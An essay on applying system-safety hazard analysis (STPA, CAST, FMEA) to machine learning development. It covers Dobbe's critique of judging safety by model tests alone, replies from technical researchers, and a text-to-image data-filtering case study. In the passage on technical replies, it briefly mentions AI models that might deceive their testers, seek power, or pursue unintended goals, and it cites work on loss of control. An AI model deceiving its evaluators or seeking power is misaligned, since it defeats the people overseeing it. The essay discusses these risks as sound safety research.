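# Machine learning development as a control structure of teams, tools and decisions

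## How safety engineers model people and machines as controllers

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for ways a system could do harm before it does any. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the newer methods, treats a system as a set of controllers that act on processes and receive feedback from them. A controller may be a thermostat, an autopilot, a pilot or an airline's management. In the 2020s, several groups of researchers began to apply STPA to machine learning. Some of them drew diagrams that included the trained model, its users and the people who collect and label the data, train the model, test it and approve its release. In these diagrams, an instruction to filter the training data is a control action, and test scores and user complaints are feedback. "Control" in this literature means any constraint on behaviour, such as a design feature, work procedure, law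 or incentive, and not only the restraint of an uncooperative AI.

### From data to a released model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers first decide what problem the model should solve and collect data that represent it. They clean the data and, for many tasks, have people label each example with the answer the model should learn to give. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match most of the labels. In evaluation, the developers test the model on examples that were not used in training. If the results satisfy them, they release the model, usually by connecting it to other software, and then monitor it because its accuracy can decline over time. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners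 in 25 countries about these stages. Many of the models that the respondents had in production were not monitored, so the people responsible for those models had no regular information about how they behaved.

The model is only one component of what people use. Kalinowski and colleagues call the whole an "ML-enabled system". For example, a railway might use a model to find cracked rails in photographs of its track. The model turns a photograph into a number. The system also includes the cameras, the inspector who reads the alerts, the office that can close a line, and the firm that trained the model and can retrain it. A model-level evaluation tests only the model's outputs on stored photographs.

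### Accidents without a broken part

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The older theory treats an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until the metal weakens and the tank bursts. Under this theory, engineers can divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their *STPA Handbook* that this method depends on several assumptions, for example that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and that feedback loops play no role. Electromechanical machinery came close enough to meeting these assumptions, but systems with a lot of software and people often do not.

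In STAMP, an accident comes from inadequate control, meaning that nothing enforced a constraint that would have kept the system safe. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly. Leveson applied this idea to software in *An STPA Primer* (2013), pointing out that a program can implement its requirements perfectly and still be unsafe if those requirements specify unsafe behaviour.

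Her school's usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The lander's engines had to stop at touchdown, which a sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect. When the legs unfolded, well above the surface, the movement produced a brief false signal, and the software stored it. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals and shut the engines down because of the stored one. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, estimated that the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The board had little doubt about this account but could not confirm it, because the lander sent no data during the descent.

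The legs, sensors and engines behaved as their designers expected, but it is less clear whether the software did. Leveson and Thomas write that the false signal was missing from the software requirements, and the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, in a report carried by SpaceNews, also found no requirement to clear it. But the JPL board wrote that the logic for ignoring early signals "was not properly implemented". According to an account in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, engineers knew of the signal and required the software to ignore it, but did not write the requirement specifically enough. Leveson reads the case as one in which every component met its specification, but these accounts don't settle that. They do support the conclusion that the problem lay in how one component treated the normal behaviour of another.

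According to the board's report, a team of more than fifty senior JPL experts had included a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, a traditional diagram of how failures combine into an accident, before the landing. They did not pursue it because the contractor's description of the software's design and testing reassured them. A test of the whole lander might have exposed the mistake in that description, but a design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly during the test, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) cites the lander as an accident that methods confined to component failures cannot foresee, a conclusion that the experts' fault tree complicates.

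In STAMP's terms, the JPL experts were controllers receiving false feedback. The board also blamed working conditions, which it judged had led to "a breakdown in inter-group communications". The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of the previous mission there, much of the contractor's staff worked 60 hours a week, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas depended on a single person.

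### The four steps of STPA

The analysts begin by listing losses, the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. These are usually death and injury, but may also include a failed mission or a leak of private data. The analysts then draw the system boundary around what the system's designers and operators can control, and name the hazards inside it. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not where the nearest city stands, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than seven to ten hazards and to leave individual components out of them. They also rule out the word "unsafe", because a hazard such as "the aircraft experiences unsafe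 flight" doesn't specify the state that engineers have to prevent. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close to each other, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance.

Engineers next draw a diagram called the control structure. Each controller sends control actions down to a controlled process and receives feedback from it, and the controlled process may itself be a controller. For example, air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the crew sets the automatic brake, and the automatic brake operates the wheel brakes. Controllers with more authority are placed higher in the diagram. Every controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of what it controls. In a machine, these are the stored values that the program uses as the current state. The controller also has a way of choosing actions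 based on those beliefs, such as an algorithm, a procedure or a habit.

An arrow in the diagram means that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the order or that the feedback arrives. Leveson and Thomas note that a controlled party may have good reasons to disregard an order. Some flaws are visible as soon as the diagram is drawn, such as a controller that gives orders without the feedback it needs to choose them well, or two controllers that can send the same component contradictory commands.

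In the third step the analysts take the control actions one at a time and ask how each could lead to a hazard. An action can become unsafe in four ways, which the handbook illustrates with the automatic brake of an airliner:

1. The controller does not provide the action. The brake stays off after landing.
2. The controller provides the action where it does harm. The brake comes on during a normal takeoff.
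3. The controller provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brake comes on too many seconds after touchdown.
4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The brake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The fourth way applies only to actions with a duration, and not to a single command such as an approval. Braking too weakly, or more on one side than the other, is an example of the second. Leveson and Thomas say the list of four ways is provably complete.

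A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type (which of the four ways the action is unsafe), the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. An example is "The automatic brake provides the brake command during a normal takeoff", followed by a reference to the hazard that the aircraft accelerates too little to take off. The context matters most because braking is dangerous only at certain moments, and designers would never have included an action that was dangerous in every context. The context must also describe the real situation, so "when it wrongly registers a landing" would be a mistake because it gives a cause of the action.

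In the fourth step, engineers identify loss scenarios, which explain what causes an unsafe control action or prevents a safe one from being carried out. The controller may break down, follow a bad procedure or receive a harmful order from another controller. Its process model may also be wrong because feedback was false, late or misread, or because the system was designed without any. For example, an aircraft's wheels can slide on a wet runway without spinning up, and the automatic brake may then still register the aircraft as "in flight" and not engage.

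The same reasoning applies to people. In an example from aircraft maintenance, Leveson and Thomas consider a worker who leaves the power on in a component under repair because she believes someone else has already switched it off. No equipment is faulty, so the analyst has to look for the cause in what one worker can know about what another has done.

STPA assigns no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even where a safeguard exists. This helps keep analysts from dismissing a danger as too unlikely. It also produces long lists, which analysts can rank by the losses at stake but not by likelihood.

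### Teams and managers as controllers

Researchers could model machine learning teams as controllers without changing the method, because it already covers organizations. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter to cases where "the thing being engineered (the product) is the organization itself". Their example is a company that builds complex products for outside customers. The analysts interview managers, engineers and, where they can, customers about why projects go wrong, and promise them anonymity. They turn the complaints into requirements, such as a rule that someone other than the project manager must decide whether a project has passed a milestone. They then draw the company as a control structure, with executives, programme managers, project managers, human resources and quality assurance as controllers, and write down the responsibility, authority and accountability of each. Finally,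 they trace every requirement to the controllers who should meet it.

The analysis finds weaknesses that no inspection of the product would show directly. The company rewards project managers more for schedule and budget than for quality and safety. Its milestones include no safety analysis, and it barely supervises its contractors on quality or safety. Four controllers at the same level share project coordination, and nobody in particular is responsible for it. According to the paper, the diagram alone sometimes reveals a manager who is trying to control others without feedback.

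This company is a composite. Leveson and Thomas had done such analyses for real clients but could not publish the results. The goal in their example is effective engineering (products that are on time, within budget and to the customer's liking) rather than safety. The chapter shows how to analyse an organization with STPA and that the method's creators intended it for this use, but it is not evidence that organizations which do so have fewer accidents.

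### A labelling rule, worked through

The invented case of the railway with the crack detector illustrates the steps on a machine learning team. Suppose the data team at the firm building the model writes a rule for labelling photographs: mark a rail as cracked if a crack is clearly visible. Two contractors independently apply the rule to each photograph, and the data team receives the rate at which they disagree. If the rate rises above 10 per cent, the team rewrites the rule.

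The data team is the controller here, the rule is its control action, the contractors' labelling is the controlled process, and the disagreement rate is the feedback. A contractor's complaint that the rule is vague is also feedback, even if it forces the team to act. Leveson and Thomas tie control to authority and to responsibility for a goal, and the contractor has no authority over the data team or responsibility for what it does.

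Passengers may die or be injured; that is the loss. The hazard is that a line with a cracked rail stays open to trains at full speed, and a heavy train on a cold morning would supply the unfavourable conditions. One unsafe control action, of the first type, is this:

*The data team does not provide a revised labelling rule while contractors are marking rails with hairline cracks as sound [hazard: a line with a cracked rail stays open at full speed].*

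The loss scenario explains why a competent team might leave the labelling rule unchanged. Hairline cracks are hard to see in photographs. The contractors follow the rule, find no clearly visible crack and agree that the rail is sound. The team takes their low disagreement rate, 3 per cent, as a sign that the labels are correct and keeps the rule. The model then learns from those labels to pass hairline cracks. Evaluation will not expose the problem because the same contractors labelled the test photographs under the same rule, so the model scores highly for repeating their mistake.

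The remedy follows from the gap in the feedback. Disagreement measures whether the contractors are consistent, and the team needs to know whether they are right. Hence a requirement:

*Before a batch of labels goes into training, the data team must receive a measure of how often the labels differ from the actual condition of the rails.*

The wording does not specify a method. Track inspectors could examine a sample of the rails, or the railway could compare the labels with ultrasonic tests. Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving methods out of safety constraints, since an analyst who names a particular solution early may exclude a better one.

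### CAST and FMEA

Leveson's school analyzes past accidents with Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which rests on the same model as STPA. The analysts reconstruct the control structure as it stood and ask what each controller did, what it believed and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. In the Mars Polar Lander case, these questions lead beyond the programmers to the experts who accepted the contractor's description and the managers who set the budget. Leveson justifies this approach in *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* by arguing that major accidents with similar systemic causes keep occurring because people too often fail to learn from earlier ones.

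Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is much older, and it works from the parts upwards. The analysts list the components of a product, or the steps of a process, and write down each way in which a component or step can fail. They then give every failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates the harm, and occurrence rates how often the failure arises. Detection runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, since a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

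risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number can run from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. STPA does not offer an order of work in this form. In the railway example, "a tired contractor marks a cracked rail as sound" might score 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection, since a second contractor labels the same photograph, which gives 9 × 4 × 3 = 108. The ranking can mislead, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to catch (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a nuisance that is fairly common and harder to catch (3 × 5 × 5 = 75).

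FMEA starts from failures, and the labelling step in the example has none, because the contractors apply the rule as the data team wrote it. A careful analyst could still add a row for the step before, "the rule leaves out hairline cracks", and would then have to ask what check could detect the omission. But the worksheet has no column for what the data team believes or where the belief comes from, so the analyst has to think to ask about these unprompted. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in many comparisons it found every causal scenario that FMEA and other traditional methods found, and many more, often ones that involved software and no failure. For details of the comparisons, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's STAMP workshops.

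## The case against judging safety by the model alone

AI researchers have also disagreed about whether to start from the parts of a system or from the whole. In the 2010s most technical work on AI safety concerned the objective developers gave a model, the model's behaviour on unusual inputs, and the harm its outputs could do. Around 2020 a few critics began to object that safety engineers had already tried and failed to secure other software part by part. Roel Dobbe, a control engineer at Delft University of Technology, has made this argument in several papers and takes most of his premises from Leveson.

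### Real cases against a list of problems

The critics first targeted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues proposed a set of research problems about accidents. They define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected, and they sort accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a workshop paper that had circulated since 2020, matched three of the problems with real cases to see how much the list explained.

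One problem is "safe exploration", which means keeping a system from doing harm while it is still learning. Two fatal car crashes illustrate it. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, after the software failed to identify her. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, after the vision system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Reporters focused on these recognition errors, but Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where everyone should have expected such errors, and that the more important question is why nothing caught them. Uber's human operator was in the car but looking at a phone, and managers could review operators' behaviour after each drive but rarely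 did. Tesla's driver could have overridden the system at any moment but relied on it too much, and the car's method of checking the driver's attention was ineffective.

Raji and Dobbe overstate the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding when they write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports more exactly that the board gave the operator's conduct as the probable cause, and named Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors that resulted from its safety culture. The cases also don't show that model tests would have found no problems. A test with pedestrians outside crosswalks would have exposed the flaw in Uber's software, though it would not have shown that managers rarely checked on operators.

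The example for "negative side effects" is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over the exposure of private data. This case supports the critics better than the cars do, because the harm came from developing the model. No test of the recommendations would have revealed the problem, however good they were. Raji and Dobbe list other harms of this sort, such as the poorly paid work of labelling graphic material and the collection of millions of faces to train face recognition.

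The last problem, "scalable oversight", arises when the right answer is too vague, or the danger too rare, for anyone to check the system often. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser for cancer doctors based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the adviser from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The project ended before any physician trusted the adviser enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe partly blame the adviser's inability to adapt to a cancer drug that appeared in 2018, but the article they cite for the end of the project dates from 2017, so the drug cannot have caused it. They also report that a Watson product for genomics did much better because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded. They are therefore criticizing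 the match between a model and its use rather than rejecting machine learning in medicine.

Raji and Dobbe call their paper an initial investigation, and its few hand-picked cases cannot show how often AI accidents have organizational causes. But the paper does establish that a taxonomy of technical problems leaves out factors that accident investigators considered important.

### Reliability and safety

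Dobbe's 2022 chapter supplies the theory behind these cases and applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. The first is "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," where reliability means how dependably a component does what its specification requires.

One of his examples is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust such a model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. This feedback loop brings the bias back, and a test of the model's outputs cannot detect it because the loop runs outside the model.

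Dobbe examines such loops using four conditions that a controller must meet: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used algorithmic risk classification to help identify fraud and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Officials acted on the system's results, but the inputs were illegitimate, the goal contained no safeguards, and nothing in the system represented what a false accusation does to a family. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. A more accurate classifier would presumably have led to fewer false accusations, but the people accused would still have had no proper way to contest them.

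Dobbe returned to the subject in February 2025, a week after the first full International AI Safety Report was published. Ninety-six experts had contributed to the report, which surveys the risks of general-purpose AI (models with many different uses). *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objects above all to the report's glossary, which defines safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs and a "system" as a model together with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. This definition of a system leaves out users, so an analyst who adopts it will overlook remedies such as training users, changing their work procedures or banning a use. Dobbe also disputes the phrase "unintended harm", because developers who know how a model tends to fail can foresee the harm, even if users may not, and should be responsible for preventing it.

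His argument against relying on model tests runs as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its context of use, including the people and organizations in it.
2. Tests of a model measure how reliably it produces acceptable outputs.
3. A system can be unsafe even though its model is highly reliable.
4. A system can be safe even though its model is unreliable.
5. Therefore the results of model tests cannot, on their own, show whether a system is safe.

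Dobbe argues that a reliable model can make a system unsafe, and gives face recognition as an example. As it becomes more accurate, people with hostile intentions can use it more effectively to single out and marginalize a group. Testing the model for errors would not reveal this harm, because each match is correct.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a safe system can contain an unreliable model, and gives weather forecasts in aviation as an example. Wrong forecasts cost money but rarely endanger anyone, because crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden weather changes. The paper also cites research on organizations that keep a strong safety record despite unreliable equipment by actively managing its limitations. But people can only manage limitations they know about. Airlines can plan around bad forecasts partly because meteorologists test the model by comparing its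 forecasts with the weather that follows.

Some invented numbers for the railway with the crack detector show how both claims can hold. Suppose one model finds 99 per cent of cracks, but the office that can close a line acts on only half of the alerts. The railway then deals with 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5 per cent, of its cracks. Suppose another model finds only 80 per cent of the cracks in any one set of photographs, but the railway photographs every rail four times before a crack can become dangerous, and the office acts on every alert. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing a crack all four times is:

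0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

The railway with the worse model then catches 99.84 per cent of its cracks, but only if the misses are independent. If the model misses hairline cracks because contractors labelled them as sound, it will miss the same crack in all four photographs, and the later inspections add nothing to the first. An ordinary accuracy figure does not show whether the misses are independent. The engineers need to know why the model fails, so they have to test it more closely and learn how the data team produced the labels.

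### The curse of flexibility

Dobbe's further argument concerns general-purpose models in particular and rests on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what an engineer can build with it, which imposes some discipline on the design. Software has no such physical limit, so developers can always add another function, or another patch when something goes wrong. They are limited instead by how much complexity people can understand. Leveson, as Dobbe quotes her, traces nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades to flaws in the requirements rather than coding errors. In her view, the greatest danger comes when no one involved knows what the program should do or avoid.

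Outsourcing makes this worse, because it separates the programmers from the people who know the physical process and the users. Dobbe sees the same separation in the business of general-purpose AI. One company trains a model, and many others build products on it for hospitals, banks or government offices that the first company has never studied. If a product goes wrong, the usual remedy is to add another layer, such as an output filter or more training on human feedback, and competitive pressure discourages anyone from redesigning the whole system. In 2022 Dobbe called large language models "unsafe by design", because they are complex, flexible and hard to hold to any reasonable safety requirement, and by 2025 he considered generative AI the epitome of the curse.

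Dobbe concludes in the 2025 brief that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. People need a particular context before they can state a safety requirement and work out what it demands of the model. A general-purpose model has no particular context, so a claim that it is safe has no definite meaning. In his judgement, more general systems also enter more complex settings, where they encounter more sources of hazard. When he asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes." For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

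### What technical researchers can answer

The survey's contributors do not appear to have replied to Dobbe directly, but other work in the field contains the materials for a reply.

Few technical researchers claim that model tests are enough. The survey itself concedes, in a passage that Dobbe quotes, that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that many researchers consider evidence from a model's behaviour insufficient, especially for models that act more independently and might deceive their testers. This is partly why some researchers study models' internal computations. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical software, also write that testing is not enough, and ask for an account of how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties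 it needs.

So there is agreement that model tests alone cannot establish safety. Dobbe's criticism still applies to definitions and habits. A field can agree that safety depends on more than outputs and still define it by outputs, because it knows how to measure them. Jatho and colleagues, who side with Raji and Dobbe, identify a more specific problem. They accept that component assessments can help, but find no widely adopted, repeatable way to combine them into an argument that the whole system is safe.

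Technical researchers have better grounds to dispute the premise that model tests measure reliability. Many tests ask what a model is able to do at all, for instance whether it can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The answer matters in every context at once. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a useful distinction here. An inherent hazard is one that a system characteristically poses, like the toxic materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the surroundings, such as bad management or a poor safety culture. They write the risk from a hazard as:

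risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce exposure by building its plant far from a town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. It can also switch to a less dangerous chemical, which lowers the risk wherever the plant stands. Similarly, a model that cannot produce the instructions will not produce them wherever it is deployed and whoever uses it. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or further training might bring it out. But if the model does produce the instructions in a test, that is solid evidence of a hazard, and people can act on it without first mapping the customer's organization.

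The same point is stronger for a model that acts by itself. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception, power-seeking and the sudden appearance of new abilities among the hazards of future systems, and called these speculative. If a model pursued a goal its developers had not intended, the main source of danger would be the model itself, and a well-run company might reduce the danger without removing it.

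STPA can accommodate this possibility because its controllers can be machines. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat an AI both as something that people control and as a controller itself. They examine how the peculiarities of AI could cause each part of a simple control loop to go wrong: the controller's way of choosing actions, its process model, the actuators, the sensors and the controlled process. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Like Dobbe, they stress that every AI in a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard.

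They also limit their method to a single kind of control loop during operation, leaving out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. The method does not address alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and they leave open whether it could apply to an AI with general human-level abilities. An analyst can include an autonomous model in a diagram of the control structure, but finding out how that model chooses its actions requires studying the model itself. Similarly, aviation safety is a property of the whole system, but airlines still examine every pilot individually.

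### Organizations in the technical agendas

The complaint that technical researchers ignore organizations was fairer in 2016 than it is now. Hendrycks and Mazeika call safety an emergent property of a complex sociotechnical system, which is close to Dobbe's first premise, and they include a control structure adapted from Leveson. They want researchers to consider factors such as safety culture, the staff and computing power of safety teams, the judgement of leaders, and competition that tempts companies to cut corners. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and others, repeats that reducing risk means dealing with the broader system, including corporations. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planners included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, has sections on defining a system's purpose, monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and making society more resilient.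 *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses both FMEA and STPA as ways to find undesired outcomes early in development.

These works acknowledge the role of organizations but do not analyse any particular one. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, apply their concepts to anomaly detection, a technique that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. They note that better detectors could spare operators from false alarms and make maintenance cheaper. They treat the organization as something a technical tool might help, and do not ask who in a company receives the alarm, what authority that person has, or what that person believes about the model. An analyst using STPA would ask these questions first.

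A real disagreement remains about probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If an event succeeds with probability *p*, the number of nines is:

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 90 per cent has one nine, and 99.99 per cent has four. Each further nine makes failure ten times rarer, and some researchers consider every additional nine worth having where a failure could end civilization. Dobbe, following Leveson, distrusts this reasoning. He argues that training a model to make bad outputs less likely guarantees nothing, and that a single number leaves out the particular situations engineers ought to identify and prevent. Counting nines is compatible with the view that safety is a property of the whole system, as long as "success" means that the whole system avoided a catastrophe. If it means only that the model gave an acceptable answer, the number of nines can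 grow while the system remains dangerous, as with the railway office that ignores half of its alerts.

The International AI Safety Report has moved towards its critics' position. Dobbe acknowledges that the January 2025 edition recommends system safety, which it describes as using engineering and management principles to control hazards throughout a system's life, with attention to organizational structures and human factors. He objects that the recommendation is missing from the executive summary and that the chapter on reducing risk deals mainly with technical methods. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that November, covers both technical and non-technical risk management practices. This addresses his complaint about scope, but not his complaint that experts treat technical and social measures as separate lists when accidents come from the way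 the two interact.

### From "not enough" to "oxymoron"

Both sides agree that safety depends on the whole system, that a reliable model can do harm, and that model tests alone cannot establish whether a system is safe. Whether "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron depends on what the phrase means.

The objection to judging safety by the model alone may be a point about language. If "safe" has no meaning without a context, nobody can call a general-purpose model safe or unsafe, and the phrase "unsafe by design" has no meaning either. A batch of steel is neither safe nor unsafe until someone decides whether to make a bridge or a spoon out of it, but steelmakers still test it, and bridge engineers rely on the results.

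Dobbe evidently means more than that, since he advises against using such models in many critical settings. To support this advice, he must show that people who build on a general-purpose model cannot learn enough about its failures, that nothing they put around the model can contain those failures, and that a simpler model would do the job with less danger. None of this follows from the premises both sides share. One of them even counts against him, because if aviation can be safe with unreliable forecasts, an unreliable language model does not by itself make a hospital or a bank unsafe.

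Dobbe's best answer is the curse of flexibility. Weather forecasts go wrong in ways that meteorologists have measured for decades, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has anticipated. This difference is serious, but how much it matters depends on the use. If a translator checks every sentence of a model's draft against the original, the translator will catch most failures. If the model sends commands to a power grid, a failure may do its damage before anyone sees it. Raji and Dobbe's judgments of Watson also varied with the use, since they found one product unsuitable for its purpose and another well suited. Dobbe's advice may be right for many critical uses, but someone has to show that for each of them.

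Some of those who share his premises draw more modest conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Goodwin and Caceres (2022), in *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems*, say that developers who don't yet know where a model will be used should document its training data, intended uses and unsuitable uses, and build in points where later engineers can measure its performance. This gives the next company some of the knowledge that outsourcing would otherwise lose, if its engineers read the documents and have the authority to act on them.

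An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, claims that testing the most advanced models will do nothing for real safety. The argument above does not support this, because it shows only that test results are insufficient. They can still be necessary, as the failure of Uber's software to identify the pedestrian in Tempe suggests.

The curse of flexibility also makes the critics' own method harder to apply. An STPA analyst has to describe how a controller makes decisions, how it represents the process it controls and what could make it act wrongly, which is harder when the controller is a machine learning model that nobody fully understands. Dobbe conceded in 2022 that it would be naive to expect system safety to carry over to AI straightforwardly, because the flexibility of AI systems complicates drawing up process models and control structures.

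## Text-to-image models: from filtering the training data to an artist's use

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It has the flexibility that worries Dobbe, because users can ask for almost anything and even the developers cannot fully explain how the model turns the words into a picture. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to such models and avoided this difficulty by not analysing the models' internals. They analysed what people do to the data before training, which other programs surround the model, and how an artist uses the result.

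The researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, wanted to know whether the two methods could reveal social and ethical risks, such as a product that serves some groups worse than others. They followed the standard procedures without adapting them to bring out such risks. They describe the work as a proof of concept, not a complete hazard analysis.

### Interviews, workshops and three scopes

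Safety analysts normally work inside the company whose product they analyse and know the product well, but Rismani and colleagues had to gather their information first. They held three workshop sessions with 15 artists from six countries, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists. The artists described how they worked, what they valued and when the models had failed them. In the second session, a researcher presented a taxonomy of the harms algorithms cause in society, and the group discussed which ones applied to the artists' work.

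The team also held hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models. They included researchers, software engineers, and managers who coordinated releases. The team took the details of data processing from the public data card (a document that describes a dataset) for Parti, one of Google's text-to-image models.

They then chose three scopes, mainly because these were the stages with the most public information:

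- data processing, from the choice of source datasets to a finished training set
- integration, where developers combine the model with other programs in a product
- use, where an artist works with the product

The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA on each scope, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

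### Filtering the training data

Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, which they filter first. The Parti data card lists six filtering steps that remove records with sensitive data, non-English captions, adult images, text associated with adult content, pairs whose caption does not match the image, and captions that are mostly numbers.

For the FMEA, the lead author asked how each step could fail and found 22 failure modes. In six of them the filter does not work at all, in six it removes too little, and in six it removes too much. The other four are unintended behaviours. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 had clear social or ethical implications, while the other ten concerned image quality and how well the images matched the text.

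The team began the STPA by deriving six losses from the values that artists and developers had described: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None of these involves death or injury, which is unusual for a hazard analysis. The team then named three hazards and linked each to several losses.

| Hazard: the system creates a training dataset that ... | Losses |
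|---|---|
| contains low-quality pairs of text and image | creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| contains harmful content | accessibility, quality, reputation |
| is not diverse in representation | diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |

The control structure has two human controllers. The responsible ML team decides what a good training dataset looks like and identifies ethical and legal concerns. The product team develops the model. The filtering software is an automated controller below both teams and acts on the source data.

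The diagram contains six control actions. Rismani and colleagues set aside the two that concern collecting source data and analysed the four that concern processing: setting requirements for the filters, setting requirements for the dataset's properties, designing new filters, and selecting filter thresholds (the scores at which a filter discards an item). They derived 22 unsafe control actions from these four.

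### A requirement that arrives too late

In one of the 22, the responsible ML team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. Rismani and colleagues link this action to all three hazards. All three could arise if the product team uses its existing filters. Those filters may keep captions that do not match their images, which lowers the quality of the pairs. They may miss a kind of harmful image that nobody told the team to look for. They may also discard most of the material from some groups, because nobody has specified whom the dataset should represent.

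The published entry describes the context only as "too late in the process", which repeats the type of the unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas ask for the actual situation, so a fuller version would be:

*The responsible ML team provides the filtering requirements after the product team has filtered the data and begun training [hazards: low-quality pairs, harmful content, lack of diversity].*

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains why the requirements might be late, which the 2023 paper does not. It retells the case as one of three behind a guideline for applying STPA to AI. In one loss scenario, the responsible ML team has too many reviews to do at once, and the product team proceeds with default or outdated filters. In another, the product team does not explain what the product is for, or who will use it, until late in the project, so the responsible ML team has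 to guess or use generic rules. People may also assume that the product's schedule takes precedence.

Rismani and colleagues write that their STPA produced safety requirements, but they print none for this case. One that follows from the scenarios is:

*The product team must not begin training until the responsible ML team has confirmed that the filtered data meet its requirements for this product.*

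On its own, this rule would give overloaded reviewers another task and give managers a reason to press them for quick approval. It also does nothing about a product team that keeps its plans to itself. So the company needs a second requirement:

*The product team must tell the responsible ML team the product's purpose and intended users before it selects the source data.*

The company would also have to give the reviewers enough time and staff to answer. None of these measures changes the model or a filter.

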